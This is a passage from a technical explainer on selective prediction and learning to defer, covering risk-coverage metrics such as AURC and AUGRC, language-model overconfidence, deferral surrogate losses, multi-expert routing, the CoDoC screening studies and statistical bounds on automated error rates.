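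AUGRC is half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are errors or only one is and it has the higher score. AUGRC also passes the 2019 test, because it worsens from 0.0039 to 0.0043 with the figures from Ding and colleagues.

In the running example, joining the known points at 0%, 20%, 70% and 100% coverage with straight lines gives an AUGRC of about 0.018. A random score would give 0.040 and a perfect one 0.0032. Solving the formula for AUROC gives 0.80, so a correct prediction has a higher score than a wrong one about 80% of the time.

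The choice of summary changes published rankings. Traub and colleagues ranked the 13 scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, and the top three differed on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors scored better on AURC, because the other method had made a handful of mistakes at very high confidence. Many of the images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so a few labelling mistakes can decide a comparison based on AURC.

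This is a good reason to prefer AUGRC for comparing methods, but AURC's heavy weighting of high-confidence errors is sometimes appropriate. For example, an operator who plans to automate only the most confident 2% of cases will face exactly those errors.

AURC is still commonly used. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, but they also use AURC as an objective for training models. They show that the usual sample estimates of AURC are biased but approach the true value as the sample grows. *ShiftGuard* and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) both report AURC.

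Papers calculate the area in different ways, so their figures may not be directly comparable. The sums above give 0.06 and 0.10 for the ten cases, but joining the points with straight lines, as *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* does, gives 0.055 and 0.095. The appendix to Traub and colleagues' paper gives the contribution of an error at rank t as (N − t − 1)/N², but counting the terms gives (N − t + 1)/N². *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions of five separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the five areas.

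Comparing scores this way also takes many labels. If two models give the same answer on a scan, its correct diagnosis cannot affect which model is more accurate. It can still affect which has the lower AUGRC, because the models may have ranked the scan differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* reports that identifying the score with the lowest AUGRC with certainty took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels, or 50% to 67% if AUGRC differences of up to 0.0005 were ignored.

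### When one operating point is more useful

A hospital runs its system at one threshold, but AURC averages over many that the hospital will never use, so it can mislead. In the ten cases, AURC differs by a factor of 3.5 between the two orders, even though their selective risk is identical at 50% coverage or more. An operator planning to automate eight of the ten cases therefore has no reason to prefer either order.

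Comparing systems by the area under the curve can even lead to choosing the wrong one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a deferral policy that did better at 50% to 70% coverage but worse at 80%, and still had a good area. A hospital aiming for 80% coverage would have made a bad choice if it had relied on the area.

For an operator with a coverage target, the figure to compare is selective risk at that coverage and a few points either side, in case the mix of patients changes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC for this purpose. An operator with an error limit can instead look for the score that allows the highest coverage within that limit, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does. Areas under the curve, such as AURC and AUGRC, are more useful to researchers who do not know where others will set the threshold. Traub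 and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC if only some range of coverage is relevant. Neither AURC nor AUGRC accounts for some errors being more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same curve while one makes more serious mistakes.

Li (2026), in the October preprint *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small language model to read reports of randomized trials and classify an outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test questions. The error rate fell to 2.6% (25 of 975) among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, and the top 35% contained no errors.

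The AURC was 0.0128 and the AUGRC was 0.0105. By the formula above, the AUGRC implies that a correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 88% of the time. That figure is useful for comparing this model with another, but the 2.6% is more useful to a reviewer deciding how many answers to check. Li gives no interval for the 2.6%; a simple binomial calculation gives about 1.7% to 3.8%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many questions share an article.

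### Errors made with high confidence

Deferring a fifth of the answers in Li's test would send 64 of the 89 errors to experts and leave 25 automated. Many systems do worse. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the least confident fifth of cases contained 50% of the errors under the paper's own method and 45% under stated confidence, so deferring them would leave at least half the errors automated.

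A higher threshold removes more errors from the automated decisions, but each additional error takes more deferrals to remove. In the running example, the hospital defers 3,000 scans and removes 660 errors, about one for every 5 scans. Deferring another 5,000 scans removes 130 more errors, or one for every 38 scans.

Some errors would remain even with a perfect confidence score. If a model is right on a share p of all cases, the accuracy of its automated decisions cannot exceed p divided by coverage, because the score only ranks the model's answers and does not correct them. Jiang and colleagues use this limit as a first check before any attempt to improve the score. They tested eight small language models on ultra-rare diseases, and the best put the right diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. If it answered only a tenth of the cases, its accuracy on them still could not exceed 46%. The only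 remedies are a better model, a longer list of suggested diagnoses or a lower accuracy target.

The 140 automated errors in the running example were automated because the model gave those scans high scores, not because of the limit. The model is right on 92% of the scans and the coverage is 70%, so a perfect score could have put all 800 errors among the 3,000 deferred scans.

Average calibration figures can hide such errors. In the image classifier that Ding and colleagues examined, confidence and accuracy differed on average by only about 2 percentage points for predictions scored between 0.9 and 1. But predictions scored between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time. Most of the others scored above 0.98, where the model did well, and they dominated the average. A hospital that set its threshold at 0.90 based on that average would automate a group of decisions that were wrong half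 the time.

Recent language models are often overconfident too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable, and had each model state its confidence. Replies were scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports the matching confidence.

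Part of a model's overconfidence may come from how systems ask for its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

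Overconfidence does not always harm deferral. If a model's confidence is 99% when it should be 90%, and 90% when it should be 70%, it still ranks the cases correctly, so deferring the least confident cases to meet a coverage target will defer the right ones. But an operator who follows Chow's rule, which compares confidence with a threshold set by the harm of a deferral relative to an error, will defer too few cases. Recalibration fixes this, but if it preserves the ranking, it cannot change which errors get through at a given coverage.

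The more serious failure is a score that does not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) had models choose whether to keep or withdraw each of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and it was right on 94% of those it kept and 94% of those it withdrew. Deferring on that signal would be no better than deferring at random. DeepSeek-R1, an older model, was right on only 25.3% of the answers it kept and 98.6% of those it withdrew. Such a complete reversal may mean the model misread the instruction, but a system that relied on the signal would still have automated mostly errors. An operator can catch both failures before launch by drawing the risk-coverage curve. The error rate should rise with coverage, but it stays flat in the first case and falls in the second.

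Asking the model again does not reliably expose a confident error. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) measured how much small disturbances changed the internal states of three open-weight models. Overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive than confident correct answers. Some wrong answers may therefore be as stable as right ones, which would make disagreement between repeated runs a poor way to find them.

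### Deferring to someone who does no better

Selective prediction also does not account for what happens after a case is deferred. Imagine two scans on which the model has a 30% chance of error. The radiologist would misread the first 5% of the time and the second 45% of the time. The system treats both scans alike because their confidence scores are the same, even though deferral helps the first patient and harms the second. Chow's rule has the same limitation because it applies the same penalty to every deferral.

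Li's data show how much this can matter, although Li tested deferral to a larger language model, not to a person. Li simulated handing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B-it, which read the same text but had no training on the task. The released version of the small model does not defer any answers, partly because an earlier test had gone badly.

| Share handed over | Accuracy, least confident answers handed over | Accuracy, random answers handed over (expected) |
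|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

With 20% of answers handed over, the confidence score singled out answers that were more likely to be wrong, as intended. The small model's error rate was 2.6% on the answers it kept, while 64 of the 243 it handed over were wrong. But the larger model got about 76 of those 243 wrong, so the handover added about 12 errors and did no better than handing over a random fifth. Using the score to hand over 30% or 50% did worse than choosing answers at random. These are point estimates, and Li claims no difference between the combination and the small model alone.

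The larger model was less accurate overall, at 87.5%, and questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. The larger model was right on only 37 of the 89 questions that the small model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the small model got right. Deferring only those 37 questions to the larger model would have raised accuracy to 95.7%. They are hard to identify from the small model's confidence score, because the larger model also found many of the low-scoring questions hard. It was wrong on about 31% of the 243 questions where the small model was least confident, compared with 12.5% of all questions.

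## Deferring when the expert is likely to do better

Learning to defer is meant to hand a case to an expert only when the expert is likely to do better than the model. Developers fit the deferral rule to past cases for which they have both the model's answer and the expert's.

### The ideal rule

The aim of learning to defer is to minimise system risk, plus a price for expert time if the operator wants to include one. As before, a is 1 for an automated decision and 0 for a deferral, m is the model's loss and e is the expert's. Write d for the price of one deferral, measured in errors. The objective is to minimise

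Σ [a·m + (1 − a)·(e + d)] / N

The price d covers only the expert's time, unlike the earlier fixed penalty c, which also had to cover the expert's mistakes.

Suppose that every error has a loss of 1. Write M(x) for the probability that the model is right about case x, and E(x) for the probability that the expert is right. An automated decision then has an expected loss of 1 − M(x), and a deferral has an expected loss of 1 − E(x) + d. Choosing the smaller loss each time gives the ideal rule:

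- if E(x) − M(x) > d, defer;
- otherwise, decide automatically.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove the rule for a deferral penalty of zero and note that a penalty is easy to add. The table applies the rule to two invented scans with a penalty of 0.05.

| Invented scan | Model right | Expert right | Expected loss if automated | Expected loss if deferred | Ideal rule |
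|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Defer |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Keep |

The model is unsure about the second scan, but the expert would do worse, and deferring would also use the expert's time. A hospital with a confidence threshold of 0.70 would let the model decide the first scan and defer the second, the opposite of the ideal rule. Its expected loss over the two scans would be 0.70 errors, compared with 0.55 under the ideal rule.

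*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", gives a medical example like the second scan. If a model is poor at detecting melanoma that lacks pigment, but a doctor is even worse, the model should decide the case despite its uncertainty. If the expert were equally accurate on every case, the rule would reduce to Chow's.

### Harder cases among the automated decisions

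A confidence threshold automates only the cases where the model is most confident. Learning to defer also automates cases that are hard for the model if they are even harder for experts, so error rates have to be interpreted differently under the two methods.

In the example of 10,000 invented scans, suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 low-confidence scans are blurred. The model would misread 300 of the blurred scans and experts would misread 400. On the other 2,000 low-confidence scans, the model would make 360 errors and experts 50. A system that learns this pattern leaves the blurred scans to the model and defers only the other 2,000 to experts.

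| Invented example | Deferring on confidence | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 80% |
| Automated errors | 140 | 440 |
| Expert errors | 450 | 50 |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Joint risk | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| System risk | 5.9% | 4.9% |

Patients receive 100 fewer wrong results in total, and experts read 1,000 fewer scans. But automated errors more than triple, and selective risk rises from 2.0% to 5.5%. A hospital that chose the system with the lower selective risk would give patients more wrong results overall.

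The 5.5% error rate is also a poor estimate of any one patient's risk, because it averages a 2% rate on the 7,000 high-confidence scans with a 30% rate on the blurred ones. An operator who uses learning to defer should therefore report the error rate separately for automated cases where the model had low confidence.

The decision to automate the blurred scans depends on the estimate that experts would misread 40% of them. If experts would misread only 20%, automating these scans adds 100 errors. No expert reads the blurred scans once the system is running, so the mistake will not show up in routine records. These scans should be among the first that an operator sends to experts to check.

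A risk-coverage curve for such a system should rank cases by the expert's estimated advantage, E(x) − M(x), because the system defers them in that order. Selective risk on this curve may rise as coverage falls, which would not by itself indicate failure.

### Training a model to defer

Nobody knows M(x) or E(x), so developers have to learn the rule from data. They train a model to minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the number of errors. They need a surrogate because the number of errors changes in jumps as the model's parameters change, and the usual training methods need a smooth slope to follow. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it would lead to the ideal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

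Madras and colleagues tried two methods. The first set two cut-offs on the score of an already trained model and deferred the cases between them. The second trained a neural network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of deferral. They tested both methods on simulated decision-makers who were inconsistent or biased, or who had information the model lacked. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the loss function Madras and colleagues used was not consistent.

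Mozannar and Sontag proposed a consistent surrogate that treats deferral as an extra class. A mole classifier would have three possible outputs: benign, melanoma and "defer". The network gives each output a score g, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x))

Write y for the correct answer, h(x) for the expert's decision and D for deferral. The loss on one training case is

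loss = −log p_y(x) − [h(x) = y] · log p_D(x)

- The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is small if the correct answer has a large share.
- The bracket in the second term equals 1 if the expert decided this case correctly and 0 if not. When the expert was right, the term is small only if deferral has a large share.

If the expert was wrong, training on that case only teaches the model the correct answer. If the expert was right, training also rewards a larger share for deferral, which leaves less for the correct answer. After training, the system defers whenever the share for deferral is at least as large as the largest share for a class.

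When the expected loss is at its minimum, the most likely class has a share of M(x) / [1 + E(x)] and deferral has a share of E(x) / [1 + E(x)]. The denominators are the same, so deferral has the larger share whenever E(x) exceeds M(x). For the first invented scan, the shares are 0.80/1.90 = 0.42 and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47, so the system defers. For the second, they are 0.39 and 0.35, so the system classifies the scan itself.

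Training the prediction and the deferral together lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who decides every case in the larger group correctly. A simple model that cannot fit both groups should fit the smaller one and defer the larger to the expert. They add an optional weight to the training loss that puts less emphasis on fitting cases the expert gets right, though Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, note that the loss is not consistent when that weight differs from 1.

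Specialisation is a risk when experts are unavailable, because the model must then decide the cases it would normally defer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training in real applications because the model will be worst on those cases. Specialisation also distorts the error rate of the model alone, one of the six figures recommended earlier. A specialised model may do much worse alone than an ordinary one, which makes deferral look more valuable than it is. The fair baseline is a model trained to decide every case.

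### Estimating the expert's accuracy

An operator who wants to apply a price needs E(x) itself, since the rule compares a difference in probabilities with d. In principle the surrogate provides it. Rearranging the share for deferral gives

E(x) = p_D(x) / [1 − p_D(x)]

The result is a valid probability only if the share for deferral is at most one half, and the training doesn't enforce that limit. A share of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right with probability 1.5.

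Verma and Nalisnick measured how often this happens on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and guessed on the rest. The estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. When they capped it at 1, estimated and actual accuracy still differed by 7.58 percentage points on average. Capping also puts the expert's estimated chance of error at zero in many cases, which would mislead anyone using the estimate to report risk.

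The fault makes the estimates unsafe to use with a price or to publish as expert error rates. Cases may still go to the right place, because deferring may be correct when the share for deferral is 0.6.

They fix this by replacing the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and each classifier gives a number between 0 and 1. In the same test, the calibration error fell to 3.01 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

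Post-hoc methods leave a finished model unchanged. A developer fits a second model to estimate the probability that the expert will be right, and the system defers if that probability is higher than the original model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this approach is consistent, but object that the original model cannot adapt to the expert. The approach suits a hospital that has bought software it is not allowed to alter.

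Post-hoc methods also help when deferral carries a penalty. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that adding this penalty to the surrogate losses weakens the classifier, because it gives a little credit to wrong answers and so makes the correct answer stand out less. Narasimhan's team identified the problem and proposed a post-hoc correction.

### Several experts

With several experts, the ideal rule compares the model with whichever expert is most likely to be right about the case. Adding experts cannot make the ideal system worse, since it can ignore anyone who does not help, but trained systems do not always behave this way.

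Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and gradually added simulated dog experts. Each was right 85% of the time on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The whole system's accuracy fell as experts were added, even though each one brought new knowledge.

The cause is the denominator in the shares, which is 1 + E(x) with one expert and 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies with several. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of 0.80 and the runner-up 0.10. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, the two classes' shares differ by 0.70/1.90, or 0.37. With ten such experts, they differ by 0.70/10, or 0.07, which makes it harder for the model to learn which class is correct. Liu's team proposed a loss called PiCCE. For each training case, it credits only the highest-scoring expert among those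 who were right.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in that repair. PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with one rare specialist, a system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other experts also got right. The paper's own loss trains the classifier with a softmax and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output. A system trained with this loss chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

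They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped. Their system was right on about 92% of images, roughly one point better than a classifier that never deferred. PiCCE was right on about 86%, which is worse than not deferring. On forest cover data, their system was right 93.4% of the time, while the classifier inside it was right 94.1% of the time. If both figures cover all the test cases, deferral lowered the system's accuracy by 0.7 points.

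Each team reports that its own method does best, and most of the experts in these tests are simulated. Operators can learn from the tests that consistency is a guarantee only about unlimited data, and that a system trained to defer can still perform worse than the model alone.

### When expert decisions are missing

All of these methods need training cases that include the input, the correct answer and the expert's decision. Standard methods for several experts need a decision from every expert on every case. A breast screening programme may have suitable records from before automation, when radiologists read every exam. An operator whose system already defers has expert decisions only for the deferred cases.

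The direct solution is to pay experts to review a sample of cases. Alves and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the cost. Charusaie's team used active learning, in which the algorithm picks the cases where an expert's answer would be most informative. Hemmer's team trained a model on a few expert decisions and used it to fill in the missing ones. These filled-in decisions are predictions, so an operator should not count them when measuring expert error.

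Alves's own method needs only one expert's decision per case. It trains a single model for the whole team to predict, from the case and the expert's identity, whether that expert will be right. The model uses patterns across the team to improve its predictions for experts with few recorded decisions. It can still go wrong if cases were allocated unevenly in ways the records do not capture. For example, if a fraud team gave its most senior analyst the hardest alerts and did not record why, the model will underrate that analyst.

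The decision-maker can also request more information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose the expert and any paid information to give that expert, such as extra details of a transaction. Each training record must include the correct answer and the decision each expert made without paid information, but it need not include every paid source.

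Some systems learn while they operate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream of cases in which the available experts change and the system finds out only whether the decision it used was right. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, the average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule in the family it considers. The system occasionally acts at random to learn about options it would not otherwise choose, and these actions include giving a random label. This may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a hospital could not give patients random diagnoses. It could instead send experts a random share of the scans it would otherwise diagnose automatically, which gives similar information about the experts.

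### Unequal costs and limited expert time

The ideal rule above treats all errors as equally serious. When some are worse than others, the system should compare its expected loss with the expert's, rather than their chances of being right, and this can change which cases it defers.

Suppose a scan has a 5% chance of cancer, and the weights are the earlier ones of 10 for a missed tumour and 1 for a needless recall. The model would clear the scan, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. On such scans, an expert would miss half the cancers and recall 10% of the patients without cancer, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1, or about 0.35. The expert would be wrong 12% of the time and the model only 5%, but the scan should still go to the expert unless deferral itself adds a loss of more than about 0.15.

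Experts also have limited time. A price per deferral discourages deferral in general, but it cannot ensure that an analyst who can review 50 alerts today receives no more than 50. Alves and colleagues also point out that staff have different shifts and days off, so the limits have to be adjustable after training. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent.
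2. A model of the team estimates the probability that each analyst would decide the case correctly.
3. An optimisation program assigns a whole batch of cases to the classifier and the analysts at the lowest total expected cost, within each analyst's limit for the day.

Assigning cases together can be much better than assigning them one at a time. In an invented example, there are two cases, and the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case. On the first, Ana would be right 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. A system that assigns the first case to the better analyst gives it to Ana and leaves the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving the first case to Ben and the second to Ana raises the expected number to 1.80.

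In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were synthetic, but their mistakes depended on the features of each case, which is more realistic than random errors. The experiments show that the method can reduce the cost of errors within workload limits if its estimates of each analyst's errors are good, but they don't show how well it would estimate the errors of real analysts. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software.

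Because analysts can review only so many cases, the same alert may go to an analyst on a quiet day and to the classifier when half the team is on leave, so coverage and selective risk will vary with staffing. A yearly average can hide the days when the classifier decided many cases that an analyst would have decided better. Operators should report error rates separately for fully staffed and short-staffed days.

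### CoDoC in breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a system from Google Research and Google DeepMind, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes the design and tests in detail.

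CoDoC is a post-hoc method. It works with a diagnostic model that the hospital cannot alter, and it never sees the images. Its training data contain three items per patient: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. Training then takes four steps:

1. For patients with the disease, estimate how often the clinician and the model are each right at every score.
2. Do the same for patients without the disease.
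3. Combine the two groups, using a weight that sets how much detecting disease matters compared with clearing healthy people.
4. Defer at the scores where the clinician does better on this combined measure.

Usually the model decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few unusual patients do not determine the cut-offs. An older approach, which Leibig and colleagues used in their German study, searches for the best cut-offs directly. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large training sets, but CoDoC did better with small ones.

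Because CoDoC uses only the score, it still makes the same deferral decision for any two scans with the same score. It accounts for the expert's average accuracy at each score, which is less than the ideal rule requires.

#### Breast screening

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. In England two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Follow-up over 39 months found 414 cancers. Unlike the German data, these include cancers that the readers had missed, so the test can show whether deferral misses fewer cancers than the screening programme did.

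| Decision-maker | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set to reduce false positives | 64.4% | 96.5% |

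As their main result, Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC, deferring to double reading, produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading of every exam, with equivalent detection of cancer and 66% less work for clinicians. Readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7, which suggests that the model decided about two thirds of the exams. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

The 25% reduction in false positives is hard to reconcile with the table, where they fall from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, or by about a fifth. The decrease is not in doubt, but an operator planning for fewer recalls should use the lower figure.

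The preprint also claims better accuracy than double reading when CoDoC defers to the first reader alone, at 15% of one reader's workload. In that setting it detected 64.4% of the 414 cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, or about 13 fewer. The researchers counted sensitivity as no worse if it was within 5 percentage points of double reading's, or about 21 cancers. Statisticians use such margins routinely, but a measure of residual harm should include the additional missed cancers.

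In a second test, on 7,074 exams from New York, CoDoC and the radiologists both detected 96.7% of cancers. CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of the other exams, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, and used 53% fewer readings. Only about 30 exams in that test showed cancer, so one missed cancer changes the detection rate by more than 3 points. The reference standard was a biopsy within 120 days, which leaves out cancers that nobody suspected at the time.

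#### Tuberculosis

The tuberculosis experiment used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The task was to decide who should have Xpert, a laboratory test for the disease. The researchers combined the radiologists' opinions with five commercial products, one at a time.

| Product | Cases detected, alone | Cases detected, with CoDoC | Others cleared, alone | Others cleared, with CoDoC |
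|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three products, Dvijotham and colleagues report 5% to 15% fewer false positives with CoDoC at a similar detection rate. A radiologist read roughly one in three or four X-rays. For products 4 and 5, CoDoC cleared more people but with a larger loss in cases detected, and it was not significantly better than the product alone.

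They then checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped with those two. They allowed up to ten separate zones for deferral and fitted the rule directly to the test data, which gives an unrealistically good result. Even so, the rule barely beat the product alone. An operator can run this check on past cases before paying for a deferral system. A poor result rules out only deferral based on the score, because a rule that used the image might still find cases on which the radiologist does better.

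#### What the simulations leave untested

All of these results come from retrospective simulations. The researchers took decisions that clinicians had already made and calculated what would have happened if the model had made some of them instead. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work, which Google funded, as purely theoretical and states that none of it took place in real clinical settings.

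The simulations assume that a radiologist would make the same decision on a deferred scan as in routine work. In practice, the radiologist would know that the software had deferred the scan, might see its output, and would no longer read the easy scans in between. Measuring the effect of these changes requires a prospective study.

The accuracy figures also count only the disease being screened for, so they leave out other illnesses missed because no radiologist read the X-ray. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that a radiologist looking for tuberculosis may notice another illness, while the software would not report it.

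The published detection rates for breast cancer combine the model's decisions with the readers'. With double reading and fewer false positives, CoDoC missed about 131 of the 414 cancers. In some of these cases the model cleared the scan alone, and in the others readers also saw it. Only the first group belongs in a figure for residual harm, and automation would have harmed only the women in that group whose cancers the readers had originally caught. The researchers had the score, the readers' decisions and the diagnosis for every woman in the test, so they could have reported how many cancers the model cleared alone and how many of those the readers had caught.

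## Bounding the automated error rate before launch

Before launch, an operator can estimate the automated error rate only from past cases with known answers. Suppose the hospital in the invented example sets its threshold, then draws a random sample of 1,000 past scans that score above it. The model got 20 of them wrong, so the estimated selective risk is 2.0%. Another sample of 1,000 might have contained 14 errors or 27, so the hospital also needs an upper limit that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

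### The binomial bound

If a sample of n automated cases contains k errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate u that solves

Σ C(n, j) × uʲ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k. The left side is the probability of finding k or fewer errors if the true rate is u. For 20 errors in 1,000, u is about 2.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

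The bound depends heavily on sample size. An observed rate of 2% gives a bound of 6.2% with 100 cases, 2.9% with 1,000 and 2.2% with 10,000. Even if it observes no errors, the hospital needs 299 automated cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

When it plans follow-up checks for its 7,000 automated scans, the hospital should therefore allow for about 200 errors, not 140.

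### Trying many thresholds on the same data

The 2.9% bound is valid if the hospital chose its threshold without looking at the 1,000 answers. Suppose it tried 20 thresholds on the same scans and kept the one with the best result. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the hospital is likely to pick a threshold that had few errors in the sample by chance. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one bound was too low could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real chance is smaller because the thresholds share most of their scans, but it can still be well above 5%.

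Many operators skip the bound and choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is within their limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this practice with 200 labelled cases and a limit of 5%. The error rate on new cases exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. When they used Clopper–Pearson bounds with a correction for all 200 possible thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the limit.

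That protection reduced coverage: in the setting with the fewest errors, the corrected method automated 55% of cases with a 10% error limit, compared with 98% without a bound. With a 5% limit, it automated less than 1%. To certify a 5% limit, a corrected Clopper–Pearson bound needs at least 149 accepted cases with no errors, and the simulation had only 200 labelled cases. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, would need 1,520.

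The hospital has two remedies: it can choose the threshold on one set of scans and calculate the bound once on a separate set, or it can use the same scans for both and divide the 5% allowance by the number of thresholds it tries. With 20 thresholds, each bound may fail only 0.25% of the time, so 20 errors in 1,000 scans give a bound of about 3.6%. Splitting the 1,000 scans in half would leave about 10 errors in 500 for the test, and a bound of about 3.4%. The two bounds are similar here, but a separate test set also protects against choices that nobody counted, such as a threshold that someone tried and forgot.

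### Searching for a threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the size of the correction by trying fewer thresholds. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence score.
2. Try the threshold in the middle, and calculate the binomial bound for the cases above it.
3. If the bound is below the target error rate, move to a lower threshold to automate more cases. Otherwise, move to a higher one.
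4. Halve the remaining range at each step until the search ends.

With m labelled cases, the search takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, and the procedure divides the allowance by the number of steps. For 1,400 labelled scans, the search takes 11 steps. If the final threshold accepts 1,000 of the scans with 20 errors, the bound on the error rate is about 3.5%.

The procedure guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound it returns. That bound can be well above the target if the confidence score ranks cases badly, so an operator has to check the bound before launch.

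Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate on automated cases below 2%, with at most a 0.1% chance of failing to do so. The system then automated 84.7% of about 5,000 other images and got 1.5% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* used the same procedure in 2026 to decide which molecule identifications to accept.

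Learn then Test, a later method from Angelopoulos's team, can avoid dividing the error allowance among thresholds. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes it, the operator starts at the highest threshold that accepts enough cases to test, then works down and stops at the first failure. The operator must fix this order in advance. The method can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, one unlucky result near the top ends the search, even if lower thresholds would have passed.

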